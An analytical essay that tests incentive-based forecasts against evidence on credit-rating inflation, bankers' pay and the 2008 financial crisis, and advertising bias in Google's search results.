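A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard and Poor's (S&P) grades bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Plus and minus signs split most of the letter grades into smaller steps called notches, and a bond at BBB− or above counts as investment grade. Most investors don't have time to examine thousands of borrowers, so they rely on these grades. Some lenders also write them into loan contracts, so that a downgrade raises the borrower's interest rate.

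Regulators also use ratings, so a high rating has value apart from the information it provides. Cato Institute's *SEC's Other Problem* traces this to the 1930s. In 1931, the regulator of national banks made them value bonds rated below BBB at current market prices, but let them keep those rated BBB or higher on their books at the purchase price. Banks therefore had a reason to want high ratings on bonds that had lost value.

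Investors used to pay for ratings through subscriptions. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. This issuer-pays arrangement creates much the same conflict of interest as when a drug company funds its own trials. Issuers want high grades because these lower their borrowing costs, and an unhappy issuer can hire a different agency. Critics have predicted that agencies will grade too generously and that investors who trust the grades will lose money.

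The rival forecast, that agencies will grade honestly, also rests on a financial incentive. Issuers will pay for a grade only if investors believe it, so an agency that hands out undeserved AAAs will eventually have nothing to sell, which would cost it much more than losing one client. This argument is strongest when investors notice bad grades quickly and no single client provides much of the agency's revenue. Partnoy (1999) disputed it well before the mortgage crisis in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, arguing that regulators had turned ratings into something like permits, which issuers would keep buying even if the grades contained little information.

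### The switch of 1974

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference as a natural experiment. If companies had become safer in the mid-1970s, both agencies' grades should have risen. If charging issuers led S&P to give higher grades, its grades should have risen relative to Moody's after it switched.

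Among bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Moody's grades were higher than S&P's until S&P switched to charging issuers, and then the gap closed. S&P became more generous only towards bonds that gave it a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees and those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The average rise was small, at about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

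*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a reply in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, accepts that the ratings became more optimistic but argues that the optimism was justified. A company that hires an agency may share private information with it, so the agency could learn that some borrowers were safer than they looked. The study found that agencies' predictions of default became more accurate and timely after they began charging issuers, relative to those of agencies that still charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits at the rated companies.

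Jiang and colleagues show that the switch raised S&P's grades, but not that the new grades were wrong. They measure S&P's grades against Moody's, and S&P may have been too harsh before. The 2014 study is better evidence about accuracy because it compares ratings with what later happened to the borrowers. Still, an agency can get better at telling strong borrowers from weak ones while grading all of them slightly too high. The information argument also doesn't easily explain why the rise depended on fees, unless agencies worked harder for clients who paid more.

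Both findings could be true. Corporate bond grades did rise in the 1970s, as the critics predicted, but only modestly, and there is little sign that the rise made ratings less useful. An agency then had many corporate clients, so losing any one would have cost it little.

### Mortgage securities

Mortgage securities changed those conditions. A bank gathered thousands of home loans into a pool and sold claims on the repayments in slices. The lowest slice took the first losses, so the top one could be rated AAA even if many of the loans were risky. Banks then pooled and divided slices from different deals to create collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank could adjust a pool until enough of it qualified for AAA under a rating agency's formula, whereas a manufacturer can't easily change its business to suit one. A small number of banks also arranged many of the deals, so an agency that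 lost one of them as a client could lose a lot of business. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, Moody's revenue from such products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006.

The commission also found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. This poor record doesn't prove that fees were the cause. House prices fell further than most people expected, and the agencies blamed the complexity of the products.

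The securities that received the most generous ratings provide better evidence. John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own model supported. The CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, by Herpfer and Maturana, reviews other studies that found agencies gave more optimistic ratings to securities from large clients who brought them more business. Honest mistakes about house prices would not explain why the agencies favoured their best customers.

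*Rating Agencies Are Playing New Versions of the Same Old Games* quotes the commission's conclusion that banks could not have sold the securities without the agencies' approval. That makes the ratings a necessary cause of the 2008 crash, though not the only one.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Kurlat and Veldkamp (2011), in *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information*, warned that too little research might then get done, because market prices partly reveal what informed investors know and each investor may hope that someone else will pay for the research. The act also raised the possibility of a public body that would assign a rating agency to each complex security, so that banks could no longer choose. Regulators studied the idea but never adopted it, and issuers continued to pay for ratings.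 Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, concluded that the reforms had failed, largely because regulators had not carried them out as Congress intended.

The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that it had inflated ratings to protect its revenue and market share, according to Stories.Finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*. S&P settled with federal and state authorities for $1.375 billion in 2015. Moody's settled for $864 million in 2017, slightly less than its revenue in 2006 alone from the products at issue.

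Herpfer and Maturana tested whether the settlements changed the agencies' behaviour by studying a much simpler product, company loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney arranged in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost nothing, but a downgrade from A to A− could add about $225,000 a year in interest. If an agency cares only about default risk, it should ignore such loan terms. But when a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, the probability of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, or about 26% of the average probability.

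The researchers compared the same borrower at different times, which makes it harder to argue that only healthy companies sign such contracts. The pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016 and did not weaken after the settlements. The pattern also undermines the agencies' defence that complexity caused their errors, because these loans are not complex. The banks that made the loans charged extra where a downgrade would be costly, which suggests they knew about the problem. Investors who later bought the loans demanded less compensation for it.

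### Private ratings at life insurers

Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to stop using ratings, but American states regulate insurance. Through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), they still use ratings to decide how much capital (its own money to absorb losses) a life insurer must hold. Lower-rated investments require more capital. Insurers may use private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the issuer or a few investors, and the rules treat them the same as public ones.

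Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion (1.5% of their bond portfolios) in 2018 to $481 billion (12%) in 2025, according to a study of insurers' filings reported by Institutional Investor. The three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while smaller, specialised firms increased their number from about 2,000 to 7,000.

In 2021, a reform of the capital rules gave insurers a new reason to want generous grades. Until then, every bond from AAA to A− required capital of 0.39% of its value. Insurers tended to buy the riskiest bonds in that range because they paid more interest for the same capital. The new rules replaced six broad grades with twenty narrow ones, and an AAA bond now requires 0.16% and an A− bond 1.02%. An insurer could reduce the capital it needed by buying safer bonds, or by finding an agency that would give the same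 bonds a higher grade.

Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, applied the new rules to each insurer's old portfolio to see how much more capital it would need. Insurers that stood to lose more from the reform moved further into privately rated bonds. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the reform raised the privately rated share of an insurer's bonds by 0.77 percentage points, about half of the average share beforehand. Insurers short of capital responded most strongly.

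They also compared public and private ratings of bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter. Insurers had to hold less capital against the privately rated bonds, by about 1.9 percentage points of the bonds' value. Correcting for this difference removed about half of the reform's apparent improvement in the safety of insurers' portfolios.

However, they attribute only about $33.3 billion of extra demand to the reform by the end of 2024, or about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers then held. This figure excludes publicly issued bonds with private ratings, and comparing more and less affected insurers will miss any change that all of them made equally. Even so, most of the growth probably had other causes, such as the general boom in private lending. Someone who predicted in 2017 that insurers would look for a way round the new rules would have been right, but could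 not have estimated well from the rules alone how large the market would become.

### Whether private ratings are too high

ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) quotes an early warning from the NAIC's own analysts that relying on private ratings could "potentially lead to the undercapitalization of insurance companies". Insurers can also have the NAIC's staff grade a bond, and the analysts found that private agencies gave much higher grades than the staff did. Across 109 securities that the staff graded first and a private agency graded later, the private grade was three notches higher on average. This sample may exaggerate the usual gap, because an insurer has most reason to seek a second opinion when the first is harsh. The NAIC withdrew the analysts' report after complaints from the industry.

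*Rating Without Market Discipline*, published in May 2026 by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, is the study that measured the growth in private ratings, and it has a much larger sample. It found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely as publicly rated bonds of the same grade to become impaired, meaning that the insurer recorded a lasting loss of value, yet agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* puts the difference in risk at two to three notches, which makes a private BBB about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. Losses were below 1% for both kinds of bond, although these were fairly good years for borrowers.

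Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, looked at defaults instead. They found that insurers paid less for privately rated bonds than for public ones with the same grade, which raised the private bonds' yields by 1.26 percentage points, about the difference that three notches usually make. Investors also demand a higher yield on bonds that are hard to resell, which ratings aren't supposed to measure, so the private ratings may be less than three notches too high. Defaults were about 0.5 percentage points more common among the privately rated bonds, which corresponds to roughly one notch.

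When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds with the same yield, rather than the same rating, the difference in defaults almost vanished. The insurers had paid prices that reflected the true risk, so the generous ratings hadn't misled them. But capital rules are based on ratings, not prices, so the insurers were allowed to hold too little capital.

In Drexler and Polacek's account, the insurer is the investor and pays for the private rating, but the ratings are still too high because a high grade lets the insurer hold less capital. This is hard to reconcile with the original forecast, because critics of issuer-pays assume that investors want accurate ratings and that agencies would therefore be more honest if investors paid. Partnoy's argument about permits fits this case better than the usual one about who pays the agency.

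The studies differ on which private ratings are inflated. Drexler and Polacek found the largest difference, about three notches, among the safer half of bonds and none among the riskier half. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), of the rating agency KBRA, report that the Columbia results are strongest for bonds below investment grade. Defaults and impairments are different events, and both are rare. Drexler and Polacek had only 64 defaults among more than 10,000 privately rated bonds, so a few more defaults could change the pattern. There is good evidence that private ratings are too generous on average, but much less evidence about which ones are inflated.

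### The industry's objections

KBRA is one of three agencies that supply most of the private ratings life insurers use, so it has a lot at stake in its reply to the Columbia study, but some of its objections are good. Cox and colleagues point out that an impairment is an accounting decision by the insurer, not a default, and that the study counts a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million. The data also don't show which agency rated each bond, so readers can't tell a careful agency from a careless one. Drexler and Polacek partly answer the first point by using defaults, though they too rely on insurers' reporting, because they infer default from the category in which insurers report a bond.

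KBRA's argument about the size of the capital shortfall is stronger. The Columbia researchers estimated that accurate ratings would require insurers to hold around $4.5 billion more capital. Cox and colleagues use a figure of about $4 billion, which they calculate is 0.5% of the industry's capital. The industry's capital would fall from 868% to 830% of the regulatory benchmark, still well above it. Cox and colleagues add that the estimate lowers every private rating by two notches, although the evidence is strong for only some of them.

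An industry average can hide weak companies, though. Gschossmann and colleagues found six insurers with private ratings on more than half of their bonds in 2024. A modest error in these ratings would matter much more to those six than to the industry as a whole.

*Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, by the think tank International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), estimates each insurer's risk of insolvency from its finances and data on past insurer failures. Insurers with more private credit appeared safer. The relationship was no longer statistically significant when ICLE looked at changes within the same insurer, and ICLE does not claim that private credit caused the difference.

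ICLE's study examines whether insurers are likely to fail, so it can't show that the ratings are accurate. It is still relevant to the effect premise, because a forecast of harm to policyholders depends on insurers being weaker as well as on ratings being inflated. However, its estimates rely partly on the insurers' reported finances, which may look healthy until losses on the bonds appear.

Regulators have moved slowly. Since 2022 they have required insurers to submit the reasoning behind each private rating, but they only began enforcing this in 2024. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge individual ratings, starting in January 2026. Drexler and Polacek say this power took effect as planned, but KBRA reported in June that the NAIC had delayed it.

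The NAIC (2026) acknowledged in March that it had no criteria for accepting an agency's ratings beyond federal registration. In May, a proposal to start vetting agencies described the existing system as "blind reliance". After public comments, the NAIC asked for a revised version in August, according to its *Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

The regulators may have incentives of their own. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reported that Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that states might loosen their rules to attract insurers. Apollo owns a large life insurer, so Rowan also has a stake in those rules. The NAIC told Senator Elizabeth Warren that month that its continuing changes showed the state system was adapting as it should.

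### Verdicts

In this table, the action is giving or seeking generous grades, and the predicted effect is that people who rely on the grades underestimate the risk.

| Case | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds after 1974 | Untested | Partly held | Failed | Partly held |
| Mortgage securities before 2008 | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Private ratings at life insurers | Held | Held | Partly held | Partly held |

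For corporate bonds, neither study measured whether generous grades brought S&P more business, so the payoff premise is untested. The response premise held only in part, since better information could explain some of the rise in grades. The effect premise failed because the ratings became better predictors of default, although they may still have been slightly too high.

The premise about effects partly held for private ratings, because the capital rules understated the risk but insurers priced it correctly. No study has yet shown that policyholders lost money. A recession would test the forecast of such losses, because borrowers with inflated ratings would be more likely to default.

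## Bankers' pay and the 2008 financial crisis

Inflated ratings help to explain why investors bought risky mortgage securities, but not why banks made and kept so many of them. The usual explanation is that bankers and fund managers earned bonuses on each year's profit and rarely had to return them when the investments later failed, so they took risks whose losses would fall mostly on other people. Most people who give this explanation thought of it after the crash, but one economist made a large part of the argument in 2005.

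### Rajan's warning

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, made the argument in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He presented the paper at Jackson Hole, the yearly meeting of central bankers in Wyoming. The meeting celebrated Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

Rajan argued that bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned a mostly fixed salary and had little to gain from taking risks. By 2005 savers had moved much of their money to mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds, whose managers earned more when their returns were high and their funds grew. Investors rushed into funds that did well but were slow to leave those that did badly. A typical hedge fund manager took 1% of the assets each year plus 20% of any return above a minimum, and so gained far more from a good year than they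 lost from a bad one.

Rajan expected these managers to take hidden "tail risks", which pay a little most of the time and lose a lot on rare occasions. Suppose a fund sells insurance against companies defaulting. The premiums add 2% to its return every year, but each year there is a 4% chance of a wave of defaults that costs it 60%. On average, selling this insurance loses the fund 0.4% a year (2 − 0.04 × 60 = −0.4). But the chance of avoiding such a wave for five years is 0.96⁵, or about 82%, so most managers who do this will look skilled for five years and collect bonuses for it.

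Rajan also expected managers to herd into the same investments, because someone who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market and find another job. In a boom, many funds would then be exposed to the same rare disaster, especially if low interest rates had led them to seek higher returns. Banks would make this worse, since they could sell loans to the funds. In housing, for example, he thought banks would supply whatever mortgages were in demand, however risky. If losses then reached the banks and nobody knew which ones were in trouble, they might stop lending to one another. He thought financial change had made the world better off overall, but might have created a "greater (albeit still small)" probability of a catastrophic meltdown.

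Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005) with the opposite forecast, also based on incentives. He pointed out that most fund managers work for institutions that are "in the market for the long haul". These institutions, he argued, would lose customers if they disguised their risks, so they would design pay to prevent it. He added that share prices had plunged and defaults had risen in 2001–03 without cutting off credit to the economy. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the meeting that he found the premise of Rajan's paper "largely misguided".

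Rajan also relied on reputation, saying in a footnote that banks selling pools of loans would stay honest because they hoped to sell more. Banks later paid tens of billions of dollars to settle claims that they had misdescribed the mortgages they sold.

Two years after Rajan's speech, banks became reluctant to lend to one another. In September 2008 Lehman Brothers failed and the American government rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold guarantees against defaults on mortgage securities, much like the guarantees in his example. Rajan was right that the danger was growing, and he was unusually specific about how a crisis could happen. He was less accurate about where the worst losses would occur. He worried most about fund managers, and he expected banks to be left with the slices that took the first losses, but many of the securities that caused banks to fail had AAA ratings.

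Rajan said almost nothing about size or timing in his forecast. He gave no date or probability, and many more years of calm would not have disproved his warning of a small chance. Suppose his view implied a 3% chance of a meltdown within a few years and Kohn's implied 1%. A meltdown then triples the odds that Rajan was right rather than Kohn. That is decent evidence but not proof, and it doesn't establish whether pay was the cause.

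### From the mortgage broker to the bonus

In the full incentive account, which others filled in after the crash, everyone from mortgage brokers to bank executives could profit from a loan that was likely to fail, provided it failed later. A mortgage broker earned a fee for each loan, whether or not the borrower repaid it. The lender soon sold the loan to an investment bank, so it had less reason to check whether the borrower could afford it. The investment bank pooled the loans, paid an agency to rate slices of the pool, and earned fees from selling them. Its traders collected bonuses that year. Fund managers bought the slices because they paid a little more interest than other bonds with the same rating. Bank executives owned shares and options that rose with profits, while part of the loss in a collapse would fall on the bank's creditors and on taxpayers.

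The business grew as this account would predict. Subprime lending, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit, rose from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005 (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007, *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*). The share of these loans that lenders securitised, or turned into securities, rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

### Whether lenders stopped checking

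Keys and colleagues tested whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when loans are easier to sell. They compared loans on either side of a credit-score cutoff, because loans that lenders sell may differ from loans they keep for many reasons, and comparing default rates between those two groups proves little. American lenders give each borrower a credit score, and in the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, advised against lending to anyone who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted the same rule, which made a loan to someone with 621 easier to sell than a loan to someone with 619. The two borrowers are almost equally risky, so if loans just above the cutoff default more often, lenders must have checked them less carefully.

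Among subprime loans made between 2001 and 2006 with little documentation of the borrower's income, lenders securitised about twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years, a difference of about half a percentage point to one point, given the average default rate of 5%. Loans with full documentation had a similar cutoff at 600, but their default rate didn't jump there. This fits the theory, because a lender who has all the paperwork has less left to find out about the borrower.

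*Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) gives a different reason for the jump at 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to use the cutoff, and it spread further through the software lenders used to assess applications. Lenders therefore examined applicants below 620 more closely, whether or not they meant to sell the loan. They rejected more of these applicants, and the ones they accepted were safer than their scores suggested.

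The main data in the original study covered only securitised loans, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and sells 90, then makes 200 loans at 621 and sells 180. The number of loans sold has doubled, but the chance of selling any one loan is still 90%, so the lender's reason to check borrowers is unchanged. Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans the lenders kept, and in several samples the number of loans and the default rate jumped at the cutoff while the share sold did not. The jump at 620 also appeared in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had stopped buying.

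The original researchers replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that 18% of the relevant loans had moved between the two kinds of owner. They also pointed to an example in the reply in which the share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 percentage points at the cutoff, from over 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points. So small a change in the chance of a sale seems unlikely to have made lenders that much more careless. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) still found an effect for poorly documented subprime loans, and added that lenders could also sell some of these loans faster.

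Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger argument about the cutoff. Securitisation may still have encouraged careless lending, because several studies that don't depend on the cutoff also link the two. It is less clear how much of the crash securitisation explains. Even the original estimate, of a percentage point or less, is small compared with the 50% rise in subprime delinquencies between 2005 and 2007. But that estimate compares loans that were all fairly easy to sell, so it may understate the effect when a lender can sell almost everything.

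### What the bankers did with their own money

The strongest form of the incentive account is that people on Wall Street knew a crash was coming and carried on because they would keep their bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by tracing bankers' own home purchases and sales through public property records. They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a securitisation conference in Las Vegas in early 2006, and compared them with 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

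Someone who expected house prices to collapse would sell or, since moving is expensive and crashes are hard to time, at least avoid buying more property. The managers did neither. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive homes at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference between managers and analysts is statistically significant, but the difference between managers and lawyers is not. The managers bought at an especially high rate in Southern California, where the boom was bigger, and their property investments did worse overall than those of either comparison group.

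The managers may have bought homes because their incomes had risen quickly. But anyone who foresaw the crash should also have foreseen the end of the bonuses, and the managers were later unusually quick to sell the homes they had bought in the boom. Cheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether some of them had bet against housing in other ways. Some managers may also have foreseen the crash even if the group on average did not. In emails revealed by lawsuits, traders called their own products garbage, though a trader could believe that without expecting house prices to fall nationwide.

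Chief executives had even more at stake. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 American banks and found that the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times a year's pay. Banks whose chief executives had more to lose did somewhat worse, though they should have done better if poor alignment with shareholders had caused the trouble. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's stake was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more options did no worse than others, and chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crash.

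These results count against the idea that chief executives were gambling with their shareholders' money. They are weaker evidence against the idea that they were gambling with creditors' and taxpayers' money, because shareholders can gain from that too, and a chief executive who served them faithfully might take more risk. Some executives had also made so much before the crash that they could lose a great deal on paper and still come out well ahead. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top teams at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had taken out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000.

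### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

Financial advisers provide a cleaner test, because many earn commissions on the funds they recommend and also invest their own savings. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2017) uses records from two Canadian firms covering almost 500,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. Clients held expensive funds and bought whatever had recently done well, as critics of commissions would expect, but the advisers did the same with their own money. The advisers' funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for their clients' funds, and after costs both groups trailed suitable benchmarks by about 3% a year.

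Most of the costly advice was sincere. Advisers who held bad funds themselves were probably not doing so as a sales tactic to show confidence in the funds. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it, and advisers kept buying the same sorts of funds after leaving the industry, when they had nobody to persuade. Commissions do have some effect, though. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves.

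### Whether pay creates the beliefs

Linnainmaa and colleagues found no systematic change in how the advisers invested from before they entered the industry to after they left. This counts against one defense of the incentive account, which is that incentives can drive even sincere advisers because people come to believe what they are paid to believe. If pay had shaped the advisers' beliefs, their investing should have changed when their pay did.

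The reply is stronger elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues, summarising their work on house purchases, cite a field experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper in which badly designed pay distorted bank loan officers' judgement. The house-purchase study can't show why the securitisation managers missed the crash, so bonuses may still have encouraged wishful thinking.

Pay can also affect who works in an industry, without changing anyone's mind. An adviser who thinks most clients should buy a cheap index fund will earn little in a business that runs on commissions, and may never join it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some firms may prefer optimists, who need a smaller bonus to sell enthusiastically. This would fill the industry with people who sincerely hold views that suit its revenue, and the advisers' unchanging habits would be expected in that case. A forecaster who reasoned from commissions would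 predict the advice correctly but misjudge the advisers' sincerity.

### Why sincerity matters to a forecaster

Whether bankers believe in a security affects who bears the losses. If they know it is bad, they will sell all of it and the losses will fall on customers, but if they believe in it, they will keep some. In 2008 the banks' own holdings were a large part of the reason a fall in house prices became a banking crisis. Insiders who believe in what they are doing also have no reason to leave or to warn anyone, so a forecaster who relies on signs of guilt may recognize the problem too late.

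Disclosing a commission helps a client discount self-interested advice, but does little if the adviser would recommend the same fund without one. Australia and Britain banned such commissions in 2012 and 2013, and Linnainmaa and colleagues expect such reforms to lower the cost of advice by less than policymakers hope. Advisers' own views affect their clients' returns. Before fees, clients whose advisers were in the bottom tenth for their own investment returns earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients whose advisers were in the top tenth. Better training, or steering savers towards cheap funds by default, might therefore help more than disclosure.

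In the speech version of his paper, Rajan suggested making fund managers invest perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they managed and leave it there until a year after they quit. This would deter a manager who knew about a hidden risk but do little about one who didn't, and the bank chief executives already had far more than that invested in their own banks. A limit on how much a bank may borrow, by contrast, applies whatever the banker believes.

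### Verdicts

| Prediction | Payoff | Response | Effect | Counterforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' pay leads to hidden, shared risks and possibly a meltdown | Partly held | Partly held | Held | Held |
| Lenders who can sell their loans check borrowers less | Held | Partly held | Partly held | Held |
| Commissions lead advisers to give costly advice | Held | Partly held | Held | Partly held |

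The payoff premise of Rajan's forecast held only partly. Many fund managers and traders kept their bonuses, but bank chief executives lost heavily on their shares. The counterforce premise held because neither employers nor regulators stopped the risk-taking in time, although Kohn had expected employers to. All three predictions fell short on the response premise. People mostly took the profitable action, but the evidence that profit was their reason is mixed for lenders and weak for securitisation managers and advisers.

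## Advertising: search engines, news coverage and persuasion

Search engines and newspapers that depend on advertising have a conflict of interest much like that of financial advisers on commission, because they serve readers but get much of their revenue from companies that want to sell those readers something. Critics have predicted that advertisers would bias search results, soften news coverage, and learn to control what people want. The prediction about control has been much less accurate than the other two, because it depends on how well advertising works.

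### Brin and Page's forecast

Brin and Page (1998) were graduate students at Stanford when they described the prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

Their example was a search for "cellular phone". One of the top results in their prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. It ranked highly because of PageRank, Google's method of judging a page's importance by the links from other pages. They argued that a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those companies.

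Brin and Page also thought users would rarely notice bias, because even experts found search engines hard to judge. OpenText, an early search engine, had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and after an uproar it stopped being a serious competitor. They expected the market to tolerate subtler favours, such as slightly raising the pages of friendly companies and lowering those of competitors. Advertising could also give a search engine a reason to show bad results. One major search engine didn't show a large airline's home page to people who searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad that appeared on that search, and a better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary.

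Sergey Brin and Larry Page conceded that some advertisers would always pay, either to win customers from a rival or because they had something new to sell. As a remedy, they proposed a competitive search engine that was transparent and run by academics. They founded Google as a company in September 1998.

The forecast is better than most by the tests of a good prediction. It has a known publication date, it came before search advertising was a large business, and there was a serious competing prediction that users would abandon a biased search engine as they had abandoned OpenText. However, Brin and Page didn't specify how large the bias would be or when it would appear.

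### What Google did with its results page

Google began selling ads next to its search results in 2000, but it labelled them and did not sell places in the unpaid results. When the company went public in 2004, its founders assured investors that it took no payment for those results. A phone company could buy an ad above the study of distracted drivers, but it couldn't have the study removed. This policy made business sense because trustworthy results attract users, and users attract advertisers. Google also ranked ads partly by how likely people were to click on them, so an advertiser couldn't easily buy the top place for something irrelevant.

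The ads did take up more and more of the page. After rereading the appendix in January 2007, the journalist John Battelle remarked on the "increasing creep in the number of ads" in Google's results (Battelle 2007, *For What It's Worth*). In 2013 Google dropped the coloured background that had set ads apart, and by 2016 it was placing up to four ads above the first unpaid result on some searches. The Google engineer in Luu's account had expected this gradual change.

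Most searches still carry no ads. In an appeal brief that relies on a court's findings, the Justice Department (2026) explains that search engines generally show ads only when a query suggests someone wants to buy something, and that Google's text ads "resemble" unpaid links. A student looking up a battle therefore gets roughly the page Brin and Page would have wanted, while someone looking for car insurance may have to scroll past several ads.

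European regulators found something closer to the subtle favours that Brin and Page had described. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently while demoting rival services, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Google was favouring its own service rather than another company's, although the shops in that service also paid for their listings.

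It is less clear that users suffer from seeing more ads. Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang, in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (2024), analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for a random group among 3.3 million American users. Those users then searched slightly less than people who saw the usual ads. The usual ads also sent more traffic to newer websites, as one would expect if some advertisers have something new to sell. But the experiment tested a modest change, and users might keep using a search engine that steers them badly if, as Brin and Page feared, they can't tell that it does.

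### The American search case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in an American antitrust case that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that go with it. According to the Justice Department, Google paid browser companies, phone makers and mobile carriers $26.3 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine, almost four times all its other search costs combined. About half of American searches went through the browsers and apps covered by these contracts.

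Mehta also found that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for text ads, in a passage quoted in the Justice Department's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. Google also made the ads worse by giving advertisers less information about which searches had triggered their ads and no longer letting them opt out of having their keywords matched to similar searches. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* quotes the court's finding that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the ordinary "noise" of an auction.

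The court found that Google had overcharged advertisers, the group Brin and Page had expected a search engine to favour. A company has most reason to please its paying customers when they can take their money elsewhere, but by 2020 Google handled nearly 90% of American searches. The rating agencies were in the opposite position with mortgage securities because they depended on a few banks. Google's dominance didn't necessarily benefit users either. Mehta considered Google the best search engine available, but also found that a 2020 company study had shown Google could make its results significantly worse without losing revenue.

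The evidence in the case also helps explain why no academic search engine became popular. Search engines improve by learning from what people click on, and Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of this data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a search engine started by a former Google executive, charged a subscription instead of selling ads. It could answer 60% of queries from its own index, but it closed within four years of launching. The court attributed this partly to its lack of access to default placements.

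Mehta's final judgment, in December 2025, gave the government less than it wanted. It limits Google's default contracts to one year, as Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) reported. Google must also share some of its index and user data with certain competitors and supply them with search results and ads, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default placement altogether, or show users a screen for choosing a search engine.

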